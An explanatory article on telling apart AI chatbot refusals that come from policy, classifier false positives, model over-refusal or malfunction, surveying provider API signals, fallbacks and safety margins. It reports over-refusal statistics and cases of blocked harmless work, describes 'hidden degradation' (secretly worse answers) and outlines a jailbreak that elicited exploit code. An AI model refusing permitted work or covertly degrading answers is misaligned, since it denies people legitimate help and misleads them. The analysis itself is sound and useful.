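# Telling users whether an AI refusal is policy, a classifier error or a bug

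## What can cause a chatbot to refuse?

An AI chatbot refuses when the model declines a task or another part of the system blocks the request or the answer. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot refuse some requests for reasons their makers intend, such as a rule against helping to build weapons. They also refuse by mistake, when a filter misreads a harmless sentence or software breaks. The provider, the company that runs the model and its safeguards, can often find out which of these happened, but the user usually sees a short message that would fit any of them.

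In *Silenced by Design*, El Touny (2026) describes asking Copilot, Microsoft's assistant, to summarise two public documents on the use of AI in the Gaza war: a +972 Magazine article about Lavender, an Israeli military AI system, and a report from the SETA Foundation, a think tank. Copilot declined, citing "blocked content". To find out whether the refusal was a glitch or deliberate, she gave the same task to ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and all three wrote the summaries. Copilot declined again when she retried it later. She concluded that its developer had blocked the material on purpose, perhaps because of the politics or the graphic violence.

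These tests were sensible, but they leave the cause of the refusal uncertain. The second refusal makes a passing glitch unlikely, but a filter that misjudged the article once would probably misjudge it again. The success of the other chatbots shows that the task was possible and that three other companies allowed it, but not whether Microsoft meant to block it. Copilot gave a fuller reason when she pressed it, but a model that writes such an explanation may have no record of what a separate filter did. The GDELT Project's *How LLM Guardrails Often Prove Fatal To Breaking & Major Story News Analysis* describes a similar problem. The project, which monitors news around the world, could not get major commercial models to summarise coverage of Gaza, and it blamed false positives. The two users made much the same request but reached opposite diagnoses, and neither could inspect the system to check.

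### The path of a request

A language model is one of several programs that handle a message. OpenAI describes its safety approach as layers: refusals trained into the model, classifiers around the model, and detection of abuse after it happens. Products differ in which layers they have and in what order, but a request can stop at any of the following points.

The provider can check who sent a message before anything reads it. Providers do not serve every country, so a traveller may find the whole service unavailable. They also ban people. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, explains that after a high-confidence policy violation OpenAI blocks an individual user's identifier, and every later GPT-5 request under that identifier returns an error. If an account has recently sent many risky-looking requests about cybersecurity or biology, OpenAI may temporarily run extra checks on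 everything it sends to certain models, whatever the subject. This milder measure is easier to mistake for something else, because a harmless question can stall on account of earlier, unrelated requests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that ChatGPT further restricts sexual content and gore for users whom the company believes to be under 18. An adult whom the system mistakes for a minor would face the same limits.

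Next, an input classifier can block the request. Safety classifiers like this one are separate automated systems that check requests or answers and block those they flag as harmful. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* describes the one on Azure OpenAI, the service through which many businesses use OpenAI's models. This classifier checks text for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and rates each at one of four severity levels. A prompt rated above the chosen level returns an error instead of an answer.

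A classifier may check far more than what the user typed. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that the company's checks cover everything the model reads, including files, search results and stored memories. If an input filter stopped El Touny in the Copilot case, the trigger was more likely the attached article, which dealt with killing, than the request to "Summarise this".

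If the request gets through, the model itself may decline. Providers teach it to do this after the main training, first with examples of good replies, including refusals, and then by rewarding the replies that human or automated raters prefer. OpenAI (2025) describes the aim as a model that follows instructions except in "specific categories that require refusal or safe completion" (a safe completion gives the harmless part of an answer). The model learns a tendency to refuse, which can extend to requests that only resemble the forbidden ones.

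A refusal by the model arrives as ordinary prose in the chatbot's voice, often with a reason attached. The reason is a poor guide to the cause. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. In 77% of cases the model did not comply and replied in its own words. In another 2% a safety filter blocked the request, and this showed up as an error. Among the worded refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 23% gave none, and only 6% pointed to a policy or guideline, although providers' policies do forbid much of what the prompts asked for. Style also varied by model: Claude Opus 4.6 gave ethical grounds in 92% of its refusals, while the older GPT-4o gave no reason in 92% of its own. A user who gets a moral lecture from one and a bare "no" from the other may have run into the same kind of rule. (All the prompts were harmful and went in through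 a developer interface, so the 2% says little about how often filters stop ordinary users.)

A second round of classifiers can check the answer. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI added classifiers that monitor the model's internal activity while it writes and can halt an unsafe answer partway. On Azure, an answer that appears word by word stops at the flagged passage, while one the application requests whole usually comes back empty. The user may see half a paragraph, or a notice instead of an answer. An innocent question can fail at this stage because of something in the reply.

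Many chatbots are run by an application developer, a company or person that builds a product on a model from a provider such as OpenAI or Anthropic. The developer's instructions, which the user usually can't see, reach the model along with the user's message, and the developer can also set or add filters of its own. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its models to behave, gives the example of an airline whose customer-service bot has the instruction "Do not discuss current weather conditions even if asked to." A passenger who asks about the storm outside gets a refusal that seems absurd, but the airline probably has a sound reason, which is to avoid appearing to forecast delays. Askell and colleagues want Claude to follow such an instruction and still tell the passenger that it cannot help with the topic, even if it cannot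 explain why.

The last stage is delivery, when the application displays what it received. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three kinds of refusal, each of which reaches the developer in a different form: a classifier stopped the answer, the input failed a validation check, or the model wrote a refusal. Anthropic lets the developer word the message users see, and the developer may well write "Something went wrong" for the first two. An application that checks only for errors can miss a classifier's refusal, because it arrives marked as a successful response.

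### What the terms mean

A *policy refusal* is the refusal of a request that the provider or application developer intended their rules to block. The airline bot's refusal to discuss the weather is a policy refusal, even if it seems odd to the passenger.

A safety classifier produces a *false positive* when it blocks content that the rules were meant to allow. In *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, a post on Microsoft's support site, a developer reports that the filter blocked a chatbot's opening question in French as "Sexual (medium)". The question asked users whether they preferred the formal or the informal word for "you".

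A *malfunction* is an unintended refusal or block caused by a software, configuration or routing fault. For example, an update might accidentally give a recipe app the filter settings of a children's product, so that the app blocks a question about red wine in a stew. The rule and the classifier may both be fine, with the fault in how they are connected. A fault can also let through a prompt that would normally be blocked. When Azure's content filter is down or too slow, Microsoft lets the request through unfiltered, so a prompt that is blocked on Monday may succeed during an outage on Tuesday. A user might then conclude that Monday's block was the bug, when the fault actually occurred on Tuesday.

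*Over-refusal* means refusing harmless requests, whether the model or a classifier does it. In OpenAI's example, a shopkeeper asks which shoplifting methods to look out for, and the chatbot should list some instead of replying "I can't help with that." Models that score higher on safety also tend to over-refuse more. *Blind Refusal* (Pattison, Manuali and Lazar, 2026) cites a study by Cui and colleagues that found a correlation of 0.89 between the two across 32 models. But they don't always rise together. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones.

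In a *fallback*, the system sends a blocked request to a less capable model to answer. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a fallback in Claude Fable 5 that sends a request to Opus 5 when a biology classifier fires. For a time, even someone who wanted help with ordinary lab results could get an answer from the weaker model. Systems also switch models for reasons unrelated to whether a request is allowed. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that picks a model based on the difficulty of the task, and smaller models that take over once a user reaches a usage limit.

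*Hidden degradation* is deliberately giving a worse answer without telling the user. For example, a student asks for help with a program, and the system supplies weak code as though it were the best available, so the student doesn't know there is anything to complain about. Askell and colleagues rule this out for Claude, which may decline part of a task but should make that clear. Anthropic nevertheless launched Fable 5 with an invisible safeguard on work to develop advanced AI models. The discussion thread *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash* reproduces a June 2026 statement in which the company promised that flagged requests would visibly fall back instead.

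All of these differ from inability. A chatbot that cannot open a file, or has no information about yesterday's match, is not enforcing anything. In *Cannot or Should Not?*, von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024) count inabilities as refusals too, and sort all refusals into 16 categories under the two headings of their title. "Should not" includes privacy, legal compliance and dangerous information, while "cannot" covers missing tools, skills or information and requests that make no sense. Reserving "refusal" for the "should not" group is more useful to someone deciding what to do next, because an appeal cannot make a text-only model able to draw. The two groups are easy to confuse because chatbots say "I can't help with that" in both cases. Li and colleagues found that in about 1% of refusals of harmful prompts, the model claimed to be unable to help.

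### Why the categories overlap

Many real refusals don't fit neatly under rule, misjudgment or fault, and the lab results refusal is one of them. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because it judged that the model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon. It knew that this would block harmless questions too. In August 2026 it rewrote the rules that its classifier learns from, describing benign uses in detail, and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in its tests. Anthropic calls the earlier blocks false positives, but they are better described as policy refusals under a very coarse rule. Anthropic had deliberately blocked probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and the classifier was working much as its designers expected. A user asking about a blood test could not have known that.

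In the French chatbot's case, by contrast, the rule against sexual content was reasonable, but Microsoft's classifier wrongly applied it to a question about pronouns. The block also depended on the filter's severity threshold, which Azure customers can adjust. A setting that stopped only "high" content would have let the sentence pass, so the developer might have been able to prevent the block.

Some refusals may have no rule behind them. El Touny reports a case in which a ChatGPT user asked about a technical control in the US government's AI Action Plan. The model declined on safety grounds, then answered when the user rephrased the question. Pattison and colleagues looked for a related pattern on a larger scale. They generated 1,290 requests for help in getting round a rule, most of them involving rules that were unjust, absurd, illegitimate or open to a fair exception. One type of case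 involved a housing policy that discriminates against families. They kept only cases in which a reasonable person would see the problem at once, and tested 18 model configurations on them. The models refused 75.4% of the requests to evade these defective rules. In 57.5% of cases they engaged with the reason the rule did not deserve obedience, but this did not stop them from refusing.

Pattison and colleagues call this a failure of moral reasoning, which seems right for many of the cases. It is harder to tell whether it is also a failure to follow policy. A provider might want its model to be reluctant to help people break rules, even bad ones, or it might never have considered the matter and trained the model this way by accident. The refusals would read the same in both cases, and Pattison and colleagues judged them against their own account of when a rule binds, not against any provider's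 instructions.

What a refused user can do depends on the cause. Rephrasing may help if a model or classifier misread the request, but OpenAI warns that new wording does not change whether a request is allowed. If a rule blocks professional work, the user can sometimes get verified access, under which the provider relaxes safeguards for users whose identity and purpose it has checked.

| Cause | Who can fix it | What the user should do next |
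|---|---|---|
| Provider's rule | The provider | Read the usage policy; apply for verified access if the work qualifies |
| Application developer's rule | The application developer | Ask the developer, or use a general-purpose chatbot |
| False positive | The provider; sometimes the developer, through filter settings | Remove unneeded material, retry, and report the block |
| Over-refusal by the model | The provider, through training | Rephrase or add context, and report the answer |
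| Malfunction | Whoever runs the faulty software | Retry later; send support the exact message, time and request ID |
| Inability | The provider or developer, if a tool or data would help | Supply what is missing, or use another tool |

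## What do today's systems tell people when they refuse?

To choose a row in that table, a user has to know what caused the refusal, and the obvious place to look is the system's response. The application receives a *refusal signal*, a machine-readable field or code that marks the request as refused and sometimes gives a reason. The user sees a notice, which may leave out most of that information.

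Software exchanges messages with a model through an API (application programming interface). Every API response includes a status number, such as 200 for success or 400 for a request the server rejected. Providers differ in which number they send with a refusal, and differ more in what other information they include.

### What the software receives

Anthropic counts a classifier's refusal as a success. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for developers, prints a sample refusal from Claude Fable 5 with status 200. It begins with an ID, a type ("message") and a role ("assistant"), as any answer would. The other fields show what happened:

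- `model` is `claude-fable-5`. After a fallback, this field holds the name of the substitute.
- `content` is an empty list, because the classifier intervened before the model wrote anything.
- `stop_reason` is `refusal`, where a finished answer would have `end_turn`.
- `stop_details` has a `category`, here `cyber`, and an `explanation` for people to read: "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm."
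- `usage` records 412 tokens (fragments of words) read and none written.

A refusal can also come partway through an answer. Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer when this happens. The wording of the explanation may change, so software should display it without interpreting it.

The category has five possible values. Besides `cyber` and `bio`, they are `frontier_llm` for work that could help build competing AI models, `reasoning_extraction` for attempts to make the model print its internal reasoning, and `general_harms` for the rest of the usage policy. When a refusal fits none of these, the category and explanation are both blank, and the developer learns only that a classifier refused.

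For every category except `reasoning_extraction`, Anthropic warns that benign work can also trigger a refusal. A developer who receives `cyber` learns the subject but not whether the classifier made an error, because someone building malware and a student whose firewall exercise was misread would get the same code. `reasoning_extraction` is more specific about the cause. The usual trigger is an instruction to write out the model's thinking, such as a "reasoning" section that it must fill in before it answers, and the remedy is to change that instruction. The instruction may well be in the application developer's own prompt, which the user who got the refusal can neither see nor change.

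Anthropic's other two kinds of refusal give less detail. Input that fails a validation check, which can include a copyright check, produces a 400 error. When the model itself declines, Anthropic returns an ordinary text response, so software would have to interpret the text to detect the refusal.

Overloads, rate limits and server faults normally return their own errors rather than refusals. But a developer can have the API retry refused requests on a substitute model, and if that model is overloaded, the API returns the original refusal. The same question might therefore be answered or refused depending on how busy the substitute is. The only hint of the overload is an extra field that suggests a model to retry on.

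OpenAI's API puts its signals in more places. When the model itself refuses, its explanation can appear in a separate part of the response, of type `refusal`. Software can recognise that part without reading the prose. Claude's API doesn't allow this. When a filter cuts an answer short, the response gives the reason `content_filter` but no category. Other blocks come back as errors. OpenAI's reference page *Cancel a response* lists 19 error codes, including `bio_policy` and `image_content_policy_violation` for forbidden content and `server_error` for faults.

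Another code, `cyber_policy`, is harder to interpret. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, it can mean that suspicious activity passed a threshold and OpenAI has temporarily suspended access to certain models. For organisations whose data OpenAI has agreed not to retain, it can also mean that a classifier flagged a single request. If an application doesn't send OpenAI a separate identifier for each user, a suspension may cover the whole organisation, so someone who only asked about password managers gets the same error as the person who set off the check.

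One field in OpenAI's responses can reveal a configuration mistake. OpenAI runs Daybreak, a verified access programme for security work, and each response records which level of access applied. OpenAI warns that GPT-6.1 Terra keeps its standard safeguards if an approved customer's request omits the Daybreak setting. An approved security researcher who forgot the setting would get refusals and might well blame the classifier, but the value `standard` in the response would point to the real cause.

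Google offers Gemini through two interfaces that report blocks differently. According to Google's *Safety settings*, a block on the Gemini API produces a 400 error with one of four codes. `jailbreak`, `prohibited_content` and `blocklist` mean that a filter stopped the input. `safety` can refer to the input or the answer, and it doesn't identify the kind of harm. Google's sample message for this code advises the reader to change the input, although the filter may have blocked the answer.

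Google Cloud gives customers more detail. Google's *Safety and content filters* lists one set of codes for blocked prompts and another for interrupted answers. An answer can stop for `SAFETY`, `RECITATION` (it may repeat source material), `SPII` (sensitive personal information) or `PROHIBITED_CONTENT`, which usually means child sexual abuse material. Both sets also include `OTHER`, which covers all remaining reasons. In defining it, Google also notes that the service doesn't support all languages, so a user could conceivably get `OTHER` for writing in an unsupported one. In *Gemini 1.5 flash prompt blocking*, a forum thread about an older model, a developer received `OTHER` for prompts that seemed harmless, and a reply called it "probably the most confusing reply" the API gives. Neither changing the safety settings nor using a new access key helped.

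When one of Google Cloud's adjustable filters blocks an answer, the cause is much easier to diagnose. In one of Google's code samples, the model is instructed to be as mean as possible and list five disrespectful things to say to the universe after stubbing a toe. All four adjustable filters are set to their strictest level. The harassment filter blocks the answer, with a probability score of 0.72 and a severity score of 0.31, both of which Google classes as "medium". The other three filters find a negligible probability of harm. A developer can work out from this that the filter mistook insults to the universe for harassment, and that a setting that blocks only "high" scores would have let the answer through.

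However, these adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, and they return no scores when off. Under the default settings, a refusal comes from the model itself or from one of Google's fixed filters, and the developer has no scores to inspect. The model can't explain why a filter blocked its answer either, because it gets no feedback from the filter.

Azure's signals are the most detailed of the group. Microsoft's *Guardrail annotations (classic)* describes separate annotations for the prompt and the answer, which give a severity level for each of the four kinds of harm and show whether the filter blocked the text. Optional detectors, such as one for prompts that try to get the model to break its rules, return only yes or no. Developers can also get annotations for content that passed, so they can see when a harmless question scores "low" and would be blocked under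 a stricter setting.

Azure words its plain-language error message less carefully. Microsoft's sample for a blocked prompt says "The response was filtered", although the model never produced a response. A separate field correctly identifies the prompt as the problem, but an application that shows only the message would lead users to look for the problem in the response. Azure uses the code `content_filter_error` to mark answers that it lets through unfiltered during an outage, but it has no code for a fault that wrongly blocks content.

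Amazon Bedrock, which hosts models from several companies, lets application developers add their own filters, called Guardrails. In Barking Iguana's *Lab 02 — Put a Guardrail in front of a Bedrock model*, an exercise for developers, the guardrail forbids financial advice, and a block produces the stop reason `guardrail_intervened`. When Claude's classifier refuses a request on Bedrock, the stop reason is `refusal`, according to AWS's documentation. The stop reason therefore shows whether the application developer's filter or the provider's intervened, which is less clear from the other services' signals.

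The developer has to switch on a trace in the request to learn which guardrail filter acted. Classmethod's *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails の検出アクションで Detect モードが利用可能になりました*, a Japanese post about a mode that detects without blocking, shows part of a trace. In it, an "insults" filter set to high strength fired with high confidence, and the action was "none". The model then answered with a list of songs.

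| Service | Layer that refused | Category | Severity or confidence | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude API | Marks classifier refusals; the model's own are plain text | Five areas, sometimes blank | No | Separate errors for overloads and server faults |
| OpenAI API | Separate markers for filter and model | For some biology, cybersecurity and image blocks | No | `server_error` |
| Gemini API | Input filter for three codes; input or answer for `safety` | Broad | No | None of the block codes |
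| Gemini on Google Cloud | Prompt or answer, and the type of filter | Yes, except for `OTHER` | Probability and severity, if the filter is on | `OTHER` could hide one |
| Azure OpenAI | Prompt or answer | Yes | Four severity levels | Only if the filter failed to run |
| Bedrock Guardrails | The developer's guardrail | In the trace | Confidence, in the trace | No marker in the stop reason or the filter's trace entry |

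None of these codes identifies a block as a mistake. A false positive produces the same category as a correct block and can have just as high a score. A block from a filter connected to the wrong product can score just as high too. Developers can use the codes and scores to tell an outage from a refusal, and often one filter from another, but they have to judge for themselves whether the refusal followed the rule.

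### What people see in the chat products

When Claude's own apps fall back to another model, they show a notice that the model has changed and label the answer with the name of the model that wrote it, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*. The conversation stays with the substitute until the user switches back. The notices cover cybersecurity, biology and some work on advanced AI models, which Anthropic at first restricted without telling users.

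A user who knows how Anthropic routes flagged requests can use the substitute model's name on the label to narrow down which subject set off the classifier. Cybersecurity requests that Fable's classifiers flag go to Opus 4.8, while biology and AI development requests go to Opus 5. Anthropic uses the same routing for Opus 5.5. This inference may stop working if Anthropic changes the routing.

Users can turn off the switching in the settings, under "Switch models when a message is flagged". A flagged request then pauses the conversation, and the user can edit the message or send it to a less capable model. But Claude outright blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning, whatever the setting.

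A file, a stored memory or a search result can trigger a fallback even when the user typed nothing suspicious. Anthropic suggests editing the previous message before trying Fable again, because the original request is still in the conversation and may set off the classifier a second time. This makes sense when the message was the trigger, but rewording it probably won't help if the trigger was in an attached report. In that case, the user would do better to remove the attachment.

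On its help page, Anthropic describes Fable's safeguards as "intentionally broad" and warns users to expect frequent fallbacks on cybersecurity tasks. This tells users that the safeguards may catch harmless requests by design, but not whether that happened to theirs.

ChatGPT's notices are less specific about the subject of a flagged request than they used to be. In June 2026, OpenAI listed the messages a user might see. During an extra check, the user sees "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time" and can retry with a faster, less capable model. OpenAI promised that this control would not switch models without telling the user. If the answer fails the check, the user sees "This content can't be shown". Some versions still used an older warning that named the subject: "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk".

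The older warning sounds more accusatory than "This content can't be shown", but unlike the newer message, it named the subject and made clear that the problem involved more than one message. It would help the user more when a recipe question is blocked because of last week's questions about malware.

OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* is the current version of that guidance. It covers ChatGPT, the API and Codex (OpenAI's coding tool), and describes the notices without quoting them. It also makes clear that a notice about an extra check is not in itself a finding that the user broke the rules, which is useful because users could easily take a delay as an accusation.

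OpenAI goes further for security professionals in the Daybreak programme, distinguishing system-level interventions, which block, slow or reroute a request, from model-level refusals, in which the model responds but declines to help. Some users see a message that OpenAI has sent the request to a fallback model to reduce the risk of cyber abuse. This message gives the subject, the action and the reason, which is more than other users learn from "This content can't be shown".

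Google AI Studio, a website where people can try Gemini models, shows the words "Content blocked" when a request is blocked. Google says users can hold the pointer over these words to see the category and probability of harm. This is more than the `safety` code gives developers using the Gemini API, but users can easily miss the details because they are hidden by default.

### How the reason gets lost on the way

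In a third-party product, the user sees the reason for a refusal only if the application developer has written code to recognise the refusal signal and display the reason. For example, the developers of Zed, a code editor, added handling for Claude 4's refusal signal on 23 May 2025, according to its release notes (Zed, 2025). Without such code, a refusal with no text may look like an empty answer.

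Code that recognises the signal may still discard most of it. In Barking Iguana's Bedrock exercise, which forbids financial advice, the developer's code reads the stop reason and returns only `guarded: true`. An application built this way could tell its user that a guardrail had intervened, but not which subject triggered it.

Intermediaries also lose detail. OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models, maps several internal error types onto each code in one of its interfaces. It returns `invalid_prompt` both when a conversation is too long and when a request has a formatting mistake. A user who sees that code might think their content was refused and start removing sensitive details, when shortening the conversation would have worked. OpenRouter also documents a separate `error_type` field, but a developer has to know to read it.

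Even the explanation can change from one seller to another. For the same category, Anthropic's sample describes a request that "could enable cyber harm", while AWS's sample for Bedrock refers to restrictions on "violative cyber content". The first wording allows that an innocent user may have made a risky request, while the second suggests that the user broke a rule. An application that displays the text as it arrives, as Anthropic recommends, would give users quite different impressions of the same classifier's decision, depending on the seller.

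Sometimes the developer can't find the reason either. In *Responses API with Deep Research with MCP Tool*, a developer describes running o3-deep-research, an OpenAI model that searches and reads files before it writes a report, on Microsoft's service. Some runs ended early with the reason "content filter". The developer saw nothing in the files that should have triggered the filter, and asked whether there was a way to log the intermediate results. The reason showed which layer had stopped the run, but the model had read a lot of material by then, and any of it might have been the cause. Such a brief reason is much less useful when a model gathers its own reading than when it answers a single question.

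In *Is there any indication within Cursor when Fable 5 falls back*, a user of Cursor, a code editor that offers models from several companies, suspected that Opus was answering some requests meant for Fable 5 but could see no sign of it. Cursor confirmed in July 2026 that the editor had no indicator. Anthropic's safeguards could move a request to Opus 4.8, even in the middle of an answer, and Cursor would still show it as Fable 5. The switch was visible only in the usage and billing records. This user was not the first to ask, and Cursor had logged a request for an indicator.

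The reply presented the switch as Anthropic's decision and as happening inside Anthropic. That is true of the classifier, but probably not of the missing label. According to Anthropic's current API documentation, developers have to turn on fallback, and the response then includes the name of the model that answered and a marker where one model took over from the other. If the same was true in July, Cursor's software was receiving this information and not displaying it.

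The way Anthropic reports a switch between models makes it easy to miss. When an answer appears word by word, the first message has the name of the model the user asked for. If a classifier then stops Fable 5 partway through, the substitute's name appears only in the marker and in the usage data at the end. Software that reads the name only at the start will keep displaying "Fable 5" above text that Opus wrote.

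For about an hour after a fallback, the API may send later turns in the conversation straight to the substitute model to avoid another likely refusal. These answers have no marker, because no model refused on those turns. An application that checks only for the marker would label the first Opus answer correctly but miss the ones after it. A programmer comparing the two models could then attribute Opus 4.8's work to Fable 5.

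## Can a provider know that a refusal was a mistake?

Even if Cursor displayed every field that Anthropic sends it, its users would learn only that a classifier had blocked their request, not whether the block was correct. Anthropic doesn't know that either at the moment of refusal. A safety classifier typically scores each request for how likely it is to be harmful, and blocks those that score above a threshold. If the classifier could identify a blocked request as harmless, it would have given it a lower score and let it through. A second, better check doesn't remove the problem, because the provider would use its result to decide whether to block, and the remaining false positives would be requests that both checks got wrong.

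Besides the layer, category and score, a provider could give the user at most a probability that the block was wrong. Suppose staff have reviewed old blocks and found that 70% of those with a given score had stopped harmless requests. The provider could tell the next user whose request gets that score that the block is probably wrong, but it could not be sure.

The provider might also have good reason to keep blocking. If letting one harmful request through does as much damage as wrongly blocking 99 harmless ones, blocking is worthwhile whenever the chance of harm is above 1%. A provider that blocks requests at that threshold knows that 99 in every 100 of them are harmless.

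### How many blocks are mistakes?

Harmful requests are rare, so even an accurate classifier can be wrong about most of what it blocks. In an invented example, 1,000 of 1,000,000 requests are harmful. The classifier correctly blocks 99% of the harmful requests, or 990, and wrongly blocks 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, or 9,990. Of the 10,980 requests it blocks, 91% are harmless.

Each further row of this table changes one number and keeps the rest:

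| Assumption | Correct blocks | Wrong blocks | Share of blocks that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 990 | 9,990 | 91% |
| The classifier catches only 90% of harmful requests | 900 | 9,990 | 92% |
| It wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless requests, not 1% | 990 | 999 | 50% |
| 10,000 requests are harmful, not 1,000 | 9,900 | 9,900 | 50% |
| Only 100 requests are harmful | 99 | 9,999 | 99% |

The share of blocks that are wrong depends mostly on how rare harmful requests are and how often the classifier flags harmless ones. Catching fewer harmful requests hardly changes that share, because there are so few of them. In the first row, the classifier lets 99% of harmless requests through, but most of the requests it blocks are harmless.

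The figures that companies publish often don't measure how many refusals were mistakes. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* repeats Anthropic's launch figure for Claude Fable 5, that fallback triggers in under 5% of sessions. This measures how often the classifiers fire, so wrongful fallbacks must occur in fewer than 5% of sessions, but it doesn't show whether nearly all fallbacks are mistakes or hardly any are.

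A fall in the number of blocks is also hard to interpret. On the blog of the software company Waxell, Kelly quotes Anthropic's estimate that the cybersecurity safeguards on Fable 5.1 would intervene about 60% less often per session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. The same post calls this 60% fewer false positives. But according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model, Fable 5.1 also allows all users to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Some of the interventions that no longer happen may therefore have been correct under the old rule, before Anthropic relaxed it.

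Anthropic estimates how often its classifiers err in each subject and uses those estimates in billing. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the company charges for some refusals even when the model has written nothing. The charge applies to biology, the development of advanced AI models, and distillation (copying a model by training another on its output), because false positive rates are lowest there. A cybersecurity refusal at the same stage is free, which suggests that a cybersecurity block is more likely to be wrong than a biology block. But a student whose harmless biology question sets off the classifier still pays, as an attacker would, because Anthropic knows how often the classifier errs in biology but not whether it erred on that question.

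In the illustration, wrong blocks were also spread evenly over all harmless requests, but real ones cluster by subject. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes tests of Fable 5 by the evaluation company Vals AI. In the main run, Opus 4.8 answered whatever Fable 5 refused. Counting those refusals as failures instead lowered the overall score only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score dropped from 93.18% to 55.56%, so Fable 5 must have refused more than a third of those questions.

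*Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* shows how little outsiders can infer from such refusals. In this July 2026 study, Fable 5 refused questions on five of eight medical benchmarks, at rates from 8.0% to 99.4%. On two of them, refusals were concentrated in basic science, such as anatomy and how drugs act on receptors. On a test of rare diseases, the model refused nearly every case of inborn metabolic disease but answered far more of the adult autoimmune cases. On a set of medical images, the researchers found no pattern. They could be fairly sure that exam questions were harmless, but they couldn't tell what rule, if any, lay behind each refusal. Anthropic was still deliberately blocking most biology at the time, so it probably intended many of these refusals.

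### Blocking harmless requests on purpose

*Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains why Anthropic uses a safety margin. The company deliberately set its cybersecurity classifiers to fire on requests it knew were "likely benign", so only requests that look very clearly safe get through. It made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

A wide margin lets a classifier catch more harmful requests. It also limits the damage from jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Many jailbreaks shift the boundary only a little, so someone who uses one reaches requests in the margin, which were probably harmless anyway, rather than the dangerous ones beyond it.

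Anthropic published this account after a dispute over one such jailbreak. Amazon researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. The US government learned of this and imposed export controls on the model on 12 June 2026. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended access for everyone. It restored access on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases. Anthropic warned that this classifier would also flag more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

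Complaints followed within days. Antipov (2026), in *Ждали прорыва — получили цензуру* ("They expected a breakthrough and got censorship"), reported on 4 July that the updated model was blocking programmers' requests that posed no real threat. Although the programmers could see that their work was harmless, they could not conclude from this that the classifier had malfunctioned, because Anthropic had predicted such blocks.

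In Anthropic's tests, less capable models such as Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tried could write the exploit code. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to routine defensive work, but then trained the classifier to block it anyway. If a security engineer hit that block in July, the refusal was policy, even if the work was as harmless as the tests suggested.

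### Is an expected block an error or a policy?

In a later post about these safeguards, Anthropic sorts cybersecurity work into four groups. "Dual use" means that both attackers and defenders do it.

| Group | Examples | What Anthropic intends |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Writing ransomware, sabotaging a power grid | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses) | Block until it has better ways to limit access to trusted users |
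| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly accessible systems | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a safety margin |
| Benign | Debugging, managing software updates | Allow; blocks are "likely to be false positives as part of the safety margin" |

For penetration testing, the classifier may have no way to tell a legitimate request from a criminal one. An authorised tester and an attacker can type the same words, and even a perfect reading of those words would not establish whether the system's owner has agreed to the test. When the classifier blocks an authorised tester, it has refused a legitimate user but applied Anthropic's rule correctly.

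A blocked debugging request is harder to classify, because Anthropic's phrase describes the block both as a false positive and as part of a margin that Anthropic chose. There is a good case for calling it an error. Anthropic doesn't want to stop people debugging, and it needs the margin only because its classifier can't separate their requests well enough from dangerous ones. A wrong block is still wrong if Anthropic expected it, just as a misdiagnosis is still an error if the hospital expected to make a few.

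But one can also call it a policy. Anthropic chose the size of the margin, knew that it would stop harmless work, and could shrink it by accepting more risk. The classifier is working as designed, so an engineer who investigates a complaint may find nothing to repair. On this view, the rule in force is "block anything that looks even slightly like an attack", and the published list of benign uses describes what Anthropic would like to allow once it can.

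Anthropic's use of "false positive" has varied. In June it applied the term to harmless requests that it blocked on purpose. In September, its system card for Fable 5.1 defined false positives as "uses the classifier is not intended to block". The card reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch, and a wider safety margin. A more accurate classifier could perhaps achieve both, but the two statements are easiest to reconcile if blocks in the margin no longer count as false positives. Anyone comparing the company's false positive rates over time would need to know which definition each rate used.

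One reasonable way to decide whether a refusal was a mistake is to look at what the provider had told people beforehand. By that test, Fable 5's early biology blocks were policy, because Anthropic had announced them. But Anthropic lists debugging as work it does not intend to block, so a programmer who is refused help with debugging can fairly call that an error, even though Anthropic expected some refusals like it.

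### Can the model say why it refused?

Many people who want to know why a chatbot refused ask it. In *When AI Rejects Your Questions*, the blogger johnmarkbryson describes trying this with what was apparently Google's Gemini. He had asked whether anyone had published a paper on using digital microfluidics, which moves droplets around on a chip, for electroporation, which uses voltage to open cells to outside material. The chatbot replied that this would go against its guidelines. He found such a paper on Google Scholar, sent the link and asked for an explanation. The chatbot said the refusal was a false positive, and that an automated filter had reacted to the combination of "digital microfluidics", "electroporation" and "electrodes" because it resembled an attempt to automate dangerous genetic work.

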